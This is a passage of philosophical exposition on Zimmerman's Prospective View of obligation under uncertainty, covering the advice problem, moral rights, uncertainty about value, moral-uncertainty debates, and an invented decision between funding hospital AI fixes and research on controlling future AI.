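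The revision also makes it too easy to discover what you ought to do. As the reviewer points out, the justified beliefs you already have would fix your obligations, so you would only need to discard your unjustified beliefs, without forming better ones. Zimmerman can reply that people are often obliged to reflect or investigate, and thereby to change their obligations. He needs this reply for people who avoid thinking about a danger. On his view, they may have no duty to guard against it, and did wrong only in failing to think about it earlier. Even that failure was wrong only if their justified beliefs at the time favoured thinking harder.

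### The problem of advice

Suppose that before Jill treats John, she asks her colleague Jack, who knows that drug A is the cure, "What ought I to do?" The obvious answer is that she ought to give A. But this answer seems to be false if her obligation depends on her own evidence, because at that moment she ought to give B.

In 2008 Zimmerman replied that Jack may be permitted, or even obliged, to give this answer if doing so is prospectively best. Kiesewetter objects that this makes good advice a justified lie, whereas Jill would take Jack's answer to be correct. Littlejohn describes an adviser who knows that the agent will ignore her, because there are too many bad advisers around, so her answer can't be justified by its usefulness. Yet she still seems to speak truly when she says "You should give drug A". She also seems to disagree with an agent who thinks "I should give drug B", which would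 be hard to explain if they were using "should" in different senses.

Zimmerman gave a new answer in 2014. Jill won't act until she has spoken to Jack, so she is asking what she ought to do later. He considers three things she could mean:

1. What am I now obliged to do later?
2. What will I be obliged to do when the time comes?
3. What would I be obliged to do when the time comes if we both did everything we ought to do until then?

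Zimmerman thinks Jill is asking the third question. Jack ought to share what he knows, and if he did, Jill would have evidence that A is the cure and would be obliged to give it, so "You ought to give A" is true. The question covers Jack's conduct as well as Jill's to handle a variant in which she can give A only with Jack's help, which he is determined not to give. She will be obliged to give B when the time comes, because she won't be able to give A. But Zimmerman thinks it would not be fully appropriate for Jack to tell her to give B when he could make A possible.

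Kiesewetter argues that including Jack's conduct brings back the original problem. Suppose Jack knows which drug is the cure but shrugs when Jill asks him. If they had both done what they ought, she would now be obliged to give whichever of A and C is the cure. So she knows that B is the wrong answer to her question, even though a conscientious doctor would give B. Zimmerman could say that "What ought I to do?" means something different when Jill asks herself than when she asks Jack. But if she sees that Jack won't help and concludes that she ought to give B, she seems to be answering the same question she just asked him.

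One could avoid this by asking what Jill would be obliged to do if *she* did everything she ought to do in the meantime. If Jack shrugs, the answer is B. This repair implies that if Jack is set on making A impossible, he speaks truly when he tells Jill to give B. Kiesewetter accepts that but says it is still bad advice, because advisers should help people as well as speak truly, and Jack could help much more by changing his plans and recommending A.

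Kiesewetter also complains that Zimmerman gives no independent reason for interpreting a simple question in such a complicated way. Kiesewetter's own theory, which he first proposed in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) and later modified, provides one. It distinguishes a reason to act now from a reason one has now to act later. For example, if you promise on Monday to help someone on Friday, you already have a reason on Tuesday not to leave on a trip that would prevent it.

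A fact can be a reason to act now only if it is part of the agent's present evidence. But it can be a reason now to act later if it would be part of her evidence by then, provided she complied with all her decisive reasons in the meantime. If Jack is willing to help, Jill has decisive reason to ask him and listen. She would then know that A is the cure by the time she acts, so it is already true that she ought to give A. If Jack won't tell her, she ought to give B.

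Kiesewetter supports this theory by arguing that complying with one decisive reason should never force a person to violate another. If Jill's present evidence fixed her later obligations, she could be obliged this morning to give B in the afternoon, and then, after talking to Jack at noon, be obliged to give A instead.

The theory would also allow reflection to reveal obligations. If you have time to think and decisive reason to do so, the conclusion you would reach already bears on what you ought to do afterwards. Harry has no time to think, so he can still be right to choose E. Kiesewetter suggests that Zimmerman could adopt this solution by restricting the Prospective View to obligations to act immediately.

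The solution works less well for Littlejohn's unheeded adviser. If the agent has good reason to distrust advisers, she could comply with all her reasons and still not learn that A is the cure. Kiesewetter would then seem committed to calling "You should give drug A" false. He acknowledges that untrustworthy advisers raise further questions, and that on his theory the correctness of advice partly depends on whether the adviser chooses to share information.

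### What happens to moral rights?

Zimmerman accepts the Correlativity Thesis, according to which one person has a right that another do something if and only if the other has an obligation to that person to do it. This thesis and the Prospective View together make people's rights depend on other people's evidence.

In his 2007 paper, Zimmerman applies his view to Ross's example of the borrowed book. Suppose the borrower has promised to return the book by Friday and must choose between two delivery services. All his evidence favours one service, but that service will in fact lose the book, while the other would deliver it. Zimmerman holds that the borrower ought to use the service his evidence favours, so the lender has no right that he use the other. She has an interest in getting her book back, but her right is only that he choose the option that gives him the best prospect of returning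 it.

Zimmerman allows that, in one sense of "debt", someone who borrows $100 owes $100 and not just a good attempt to repay it, but he denies that this settles what the borrower is obliged to do. He appeals again to the doctor on her way to a patient. If she tosses a coin between the two uncertain roads and happens to take the fast one, the patient gets prompt treatment. He can still complain that she wronged him by gambling, so his rights seem to depend on risk as well as on results.

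Zimmerman also considers whether the borrower must later send the book again or replace it. Ross held in 1930 that this depended only on whether the book had arrived. Zimmerman thinks it depends on the borrower's evidence, and that the lender's rights depend on both that evidence and whether the book arrived.

| Book arrived? | Evidence that it arrived? | Obligation to resend or replace? | Lender's right to this? |
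|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the book has arrived but the borrower has good evidence that it hasn't, he ought to send a replacement, though he doesn't owe this *to* the lender, who already has her book. A less comfortable result is that if the book is lost but his evidence indicates that it arrived, the lender has no right to have him do anything about it until he learns more.

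Littlejohn argues that causing harm can itself create obligations, even when the person who caused it had no evidence of danger. In his example, Mustard serves his neighbour Plum mushrooms that he has good evidence are safe, but they are poisonous and Plum becomes violently ill. Another neighbour, White, has food poisoning that Mustard did not cause, and Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them. Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum, which is hard to explain if Mustard did nothing wrong in serving the meal.

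Zimmerman had objected that such duties of compensation neglect equally deserving people, such as White, and may burden people who are as innocent as those they harmed. Littlejohn answers that White would be equally deserving even if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, and that nobody would then deny that Mustard owed more to Plum than to White.

The 2014 revision makes rights less secure, because they now depend on which justified beliefs other people have actually formed. Someone who borrows a book and forgets about it may have no beliefs that make returning it his best bet. If so, he has no obligation to return it, and the lender has no right to have him return it.

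The Notre Dame reviewer's example of a jury raises a more serious problem. If the prosecution acts in good faith and makes a compelling case against an innocent defendant, the Prospective View implies that the defendant has no right to an acquittal. The reviewer doesn't find this implausible, and Zimmerman adds that the defendant still doesn't deserve to be punished, because desert depends on the facts. But suppose the defence has proved the defendant's innocence, and the jurors convict because unconscious racial bias makes them misjudge the evidence. On the 2008 view, the defendant had a right to an acquittal because the evidence available to the jurors favoured it. On the revised view, that right depends on whether the jurors' beliefs, excluding the irrational ones, favoured acquittal. They may not have, because the jurors never formed the beliefs that the evidence justified.

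Zimmerman could protect the defendant's right by giving up the Correlativity Thesis, but he sees "no plausibility" in this. Kiesewetter's theory suggests another way. The jurors had decisive reason to weigh the evidence fairly. If they had done so, they would have known that the defendant was innocent, so even before they began to deliberate, they were obliged to acquit when they voted. By the Correlativity Thesis, the defendant then had a right to be acquitted, whatever the jurors came to believe.

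## What should one do when unsure what is valuable, and how does this bear on AI priorities?

In most of the cases so far, people lack facts, such as which drug is the cure. Zimmerman thinks uncertainty about what is valuable affects obligation in the same way. But as Smith notes, most philosophers who hold versions of the Prospective View let obligation depend on how probable the agent's evidence makes each outcome, not on the agent's uncertainty about how good or bad the outcomes are.

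### Expectable value

Expected value, in the usual sense, reflects only uncertainty about facts. Zimmerman's expectable value also reflects uncertainty about value and takes two steps to calculate.

1. For each possible outcome, multiply every value it might have by the epistemic probability that it has that value, and add up the results.
2. Multiply each outcome's average value by the epistemic probability that the act will lead to it, and add up the results.

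The average value of an outcome O is V(O) = Σ P(O has value v) × v, and the expectable value of an act A is Σ P(O given A) × V(O).

Zimmerman doesn't give a case in which only the values are uncertain, but the reviewer of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews does. Jill can give her patient drug B, which would partially cure him without harming anything important. Drugs A and C would each cure him completely, but making A requires killing a dog, and making C requires wiping out what remains of an ordinary kind of lichen. Her guru says that one of these losses would be immensely important and the other would not, but refuses to say which.

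The numbers from the three-drug case fit here too, though the reviewer uses none. Suppose a complete cure is worth 50 if it sacrifices nothing important and −100 if it sacrifices something important, and the partial cure, B, is worth 40. If Jill's evidence is evenly balanced, A and C each have an expectable value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, so she ought to give B.

The second step matters when the facts are also uncertain. Suppose A has only a 0.8 chance of working, and failure would leave the patient incurable, an outcome worth 0 if the dog is unimportant and −150 if it is important. The average value of failure is then −75, and the expectable value of A is 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−75) = −35.

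In the original case, Jill knows exactly what each drug will do. If her obligation depended on the real values, she would know that B was wrong, because either A or C must be better. A conscientious doctor would still give B. Zimmerman's argument against the Objective View therefore works equally well against a view that accounts for ignorance of facts but not of values. Anyone who rejects the conscientiousness constraint can resist the argument against either view.

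### Agents with bad values

If obligation depends on evidence about value, people with misleading evidence may be obliged to do terrible things. Littlejohn imagines a father choosing between two vaccines for his daughter. Both protect equally well against cervical cancer, but only one also protects against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. (As far as Littlejohn knows, all real cervical cancer vaccines do both.) The father considers the HPV protection a drawback because he wants the risk of disease to deter her from premarital sex, so he chooses the other vaccine. Littlejohn can't say whether this choice maximises expectable value on the father's defective evidence, but is sure the father fails to do what he should.

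Zimmerman can reply that the father's certainty is not evidence. Suppose the extra protection is worth 10 if his daughter's health matters more than deterring her, and −10 if deterrence matters more. The father then ought to choose the extra protection unless his evidence makes it more than 50 per cent probable that deterrence matters more. His strong feelings don't make that probable, but a lifetime of testimony from people he had good reason to trust might. If it did, Zimmerman would have to say that the father ought to leave his daughter at risk.

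The Notre Dame reviewer develops this point with the example of a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners, honestly believing that their misery counts for nothing. Surely the prisoners have a right not to be treated this way, whatever the doctor thinks. On Zimmerman's 2008 view, they can have this right, provided that evidence available to everyone supports the belief that human suffering always matters. After the 2014 revision, only the justified beliefs that an agent has actually formed count, so the prisoners have this right only if the doctor appreciates that their suffering matters. Setting aside his unjustified belief that it doesn't matter would not give them the right, because he would still lack the belief that it does. The revision helped Zimmerman with Harry's case, but this result seems a serious drawback.

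### Should moral uncertainty count at all?

The Uehiro Centre's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) uses eating meat to show why moral uncertainty should count in everyday choices. You may think that killing animals for food is probably not wrong, but you shouldn't be certain. If it is wrong, it is as serious as murder, and it brings no equally great moral benefit. The post concludes that killing animals for food is reckless and that one ought not to do it.

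Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that this kind of recklessness is wrong. In his example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that it is permissible, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks that it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that Martha may eat her steak.

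One of his arguments is against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If Martha accepts this principle and knows that she may eat tofu, she can infer from her own doubts that eating steak is wrong. So she can't coherently remain almost sure that eating steak is permissible. This result is absurd, because the question is hard. The argument doesn't affect Zimmerman, who starts from uncertainty about value rather than about wrongness. Martha can be unsure how much a cow's life matters and still be sure that, given this uncertainty, she ought to eat tofu.

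Weatherson's main objection is that someone who eats tofu only to avoid the risk of wrongdoing seems to care about morality for its own sake instead of about cows. The philosopher Michael Smith calls this moral fetishism. Martha could avoid the charge by eating tofu because the cow's life may matter. But Zimmerman describes conscientious people as mainly concerned with avoiding wrongdoing, so the objection is a bigger problem for his account than for others.

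Hedden (2016) gives another reason for treating moral and factual uncertainty differently. Some facts may be undiscoverable even in principle, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle, and not knowing them is arguably no excuse. But this doesn't help someone who must act now. The answer to Littlejohn's widget problem is also accessible in principle, yet someone bad at arithmetic would still be reckless to risk a patient's life on their own calculation.

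In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues against the claim that people ought to act on their moral beliefs and doubts. If that claim were true, someone certain of a terrible moral view ought to do what it requires. Harman also holds that people are blameworthy only if they act as they ought not to, given their state of mind. Together, these claims imply that this person is blameless, which she thinks is false.

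In one of Harman's examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to teach her, but a conservative speaker has left him 10 per cent confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Suppose that breaking the promise has a moral badness of 10 if the speaker is mistaken. The expected badness of breaking it is then 9, so to minimize expected badness, Bob should refuse to teach Sue if the grave wrong has a badness of more than 90. Harman thinks that he should teach her anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal.

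Zimmerman could say that a few speeches don't warrant 10 per cent confidence. Harman anticipates such a reply and considers two amended views. One counts only the moral beliefs that people justifiably hold, which closely matches Zimmerman's 2014 position. The other counts those they would be justified in holding, which closely matches his 2008 position. Harman objects that if testimony can justify false moral beliefs, it may justify a member of a Mafia family in believing that he ought to kill innocent people. She thinks he would still be clearly blameworthy.

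Harman's argument relies on a link between blame and wrongdoing that Zimmerman rejects. But his own theory of blame would usually excuse the Mafia killer, so he must still disagree with her about the case. Harman admits that her chapter doesn't establish that such people are blameworthy. Someone who shares her reaction has good reason to reject Zimmerman's treatment of value, though not his treatment of ignorance about facts.

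Harman lets moral doubts count when they carry information about ordinary facts. If a trusted adviser warns that pressing a button may be gravely wrong, the warning is evidence that the button may do something terrible. The guru's remark could likewise give Jill evidence that the lichen has some hidden medical use. The dog-and-lichen case therefore supports Zimmerman only if we stipulate that Jill already knows all such facts. Even then, giving B seems sensible because a complete cure is only slightly better than a partial one.

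### Three caveats to maximising

If the stakes are high enough, a tiny doubt can determine what Bob should do. Suppose the speaker says that teaching a woman to drive is a billion times worse than breaking a promise. Bob would have to refuse to teach her even if his evidence gave this claim a probability of only one in a hundred million.

Zimmerman recognises that maximising expectable value can't be the whole story. A review of *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three complications that he thinks the rule must accommodate:

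- Some prospects may be so good or so bad that they outweigh everything else, however improbable they are.
- Consistency sometimes requires people to act against expected utility.
- Two outcomes may be equally probable and have the same probable value, although the evidence about one is more reliable.

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to expected utility. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Whatever utilities we give to these sums, the two choices can't both maximise expected utility, yet neither seems foolish. Probability estimates can also differ in reliability. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of thousands of tosses, while another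 is untested and might be biased either way. The probability of heads is one half for both, but we have much better evidence for it with the first coin.

Zimmerman says his formula must be "adjusted in whatever way is necessary" to deal with these problems. In his 2007 paper, he also left open whether the most reasonable act maximises an expectation or minimises the risk of doing something unsuitable. He wanted the answer to allow for supererogation (doing more good than duty requires). For instance, someone returning a borrowed book may not have to pay for an extremely expensive delivery service that is only slightly more reliable than a cheap one.

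Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant theories of choice under uncertainty about value demand too much and do not allow for supererogation. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences. If it is permissible for the borrower to care a good deal about his own money, he may presumably use the cheap service.

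Neither proposal deals with tiny probabilities of enormous value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions human extinction as a case in which expected utility theory may give such probabilities implausible weight. One solution, which Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports in some cases, is to treat very small probabilities as zero and maximise expected value over the remaining outcomes. This would let Bob ignore the speaker. But it requires a cut-off, and a slight change in a probability near the cut-off could determine whether an enormous benefit counts fully or not at all.

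### Averaging over whole theories

Zimmerman's formula averages the possible values of outcomes. Another approach averages the verdicts of whole moral theories. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum, across theories, of how strongly each theory favours the option multiplied by the probability you give that theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord examine the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness and what to do when it can't be applied. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli had developed related ideas earlier.

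It matters how strongly each theory favours an option, not just whether the theory counts it as right. As Harman reads him, Ted Lockhart thinks people should minimise their chance of acting wrongly. If only the best act is right, Jill should, under this rule, kill the dog or destroy the lichen, since each has an even chance of being right and giving B has none. Zimmerman gave up "probably best" for the same reason.

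Averaging the values of outcomes can also give a different result from averaging the values that different theories assign to a whole gamble. Suppose you can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving two people or nobody. You are equally confident in two theories, which agree that each life saved is worth 1. On the first theory, a gamble is worth its average result, while on the second it is worth its worst result. If you first average the values of the outcomes, as Zimmerman's formula does, the certain rescue and the gamble are both worth 1, and the second theory's rule for gambles is never used. If you first value the whole gamble on each theory, it is worth 1 on the first and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.5, so you should choose the certain rescue. Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, call the first method ex-post and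 the second ex-ante, and show that several hybrids are also possible.

The two approaches can also differ about what "ought" means. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, accepts that what you should do depends in one sense on which moral theory is true and in another on how probable the theories are. Zimmerman recognises only one "ought" that matters to a conscientious person, and it takes uncertainty about value into account.

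This makes Zimmerman's answer simpler, but it doesn't help someone who is uncertain about the theory of obligation itself. Smith's Jill is almost sure that the Objective View is true, and Smith says that Zimmerman's defence doesn't allow methods like Lockhart's, Ross's and Sepielli's for taking her doubt into account. Because of the conscientiousness constraint, Zimmerman also can't agree with Bykvist that a conscientious person could rationally do what is certain to be wrong.

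Both approaches need a common scale. Harman illustrates the difficulty with the choice of whether to push one person in front of a train to save five, which utilitarianism requires and Kantianism forbids. To average their verdicts, we must know whether letting the five die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing the one is according to Kantianism, and neither theory provides that comparison. As the Notre Dame reviewer points out, Zimmerman avoids the problem only by assuming that every tenable theory can assign commensurable values to outcomes. That assumption is reasonable when Jill is unsure how much a dog matters, but much less reasonable when she is unsure whether Kant's moral theory is correct.

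MacAskill and colleagues propose other methods for theories that don't share a scale. If the theories only rank options, we can treat them as voters and give more weight to the rankings of more probable theories. If the theories also measure how large the differences between options are, but each in its own units, "variance voting" rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread.

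Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for a less probable theory can give way on issues that matter little under that theory in return for support on those that matter most. This avoids adding up the theories' scores, but the result depends on the rules for bargaining and voting, and those rules need a justification.

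### A choice between AI projects

These differences would matter to someone deciding which work on AI to fund. In an invented example, an official can fund only one of two projects. The first would correct errors in AI systems that hospitals already use and certainly produce 100 units of benefit for people alive today. The second is research on controlling future AI systems. It has a 0.5 chance of producing 1,000 units, but all the benefits would go to people not yet born, so they count only if future people's welfare matters.

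Let p be the probability that it matters. The research project has an expectable value of p × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500p, so the two projects are equally good when p is 0.2. At 0.1, research is worth 50 and the official ought to fund the hospital project. At 0.3, research is worth 150 and she ought to fund it.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same break-even point if the official divides her confidence between a theory that counts future people and one that doesn't, and both theories assign the same value to benefits to present people. But this method uses the probability she actually gives each theory, whereas Zimmerman would use the probability her evidence warrants. If a persuasive speech had made her more confident than her evidence warrants that future people count, the two methods could recommend different projects.

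The choice also depends on how the theories' values are scaled. Research is better by 400 units on the theory that counts future people, and the hospital project is better by 100 on the other. If the theories didn't share a unit, variance voting would give these two differences equal weight and raise the break-even point to 0.5. An official with a p of 0.3 would then fund the hospital project. A moral parliament might instead divide the grant, if both projects could be partly funded.

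Harman would say that p is usually irrelevant. If future people's welfare matters as much as the example supposes, the official ought to fund research even if she doubts that it matters. The official also has no safe option, whereas Martha can eat tofu. Funding research may sacrifice a sure benefit to patients for the sake of people who don't count, but not funding it may neglect future people. Weatherson makes a similar point about legislators, who take a moral risk if they ban meat but fail to prevent a serious wrong if they allow it and eating meat is wrong.

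The example also shows how tiny probabilities cause a problem. If success would produce a billion units instead of 1,000, research would be the better choice whenever p was greater than one in five million. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero could prevent this, but the official would have to decide which probability to round. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that future people's welfare matters and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the research will succeed, so that the chance of both is one in a million. A cut-off of one in 100,000 would round the combined probability to zero but leave the two separate probabilities unchanged. Zimmerman's formula uses the two probabilities in separate steps, so if the official applied the cut-off at each step, she would still have to count the benefit.

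She may also be unable to give p a precise value. Her estimate of the hospital project's benefits could rest on years of records, while her evidence about future people's moral importance consists of philosophical arguments on which experts disagree. If that evidence supports only a range from 0.1 to 0.4, research is worth anywhere from 50 to 200, and she can't use the calculation to decide which project to fund.
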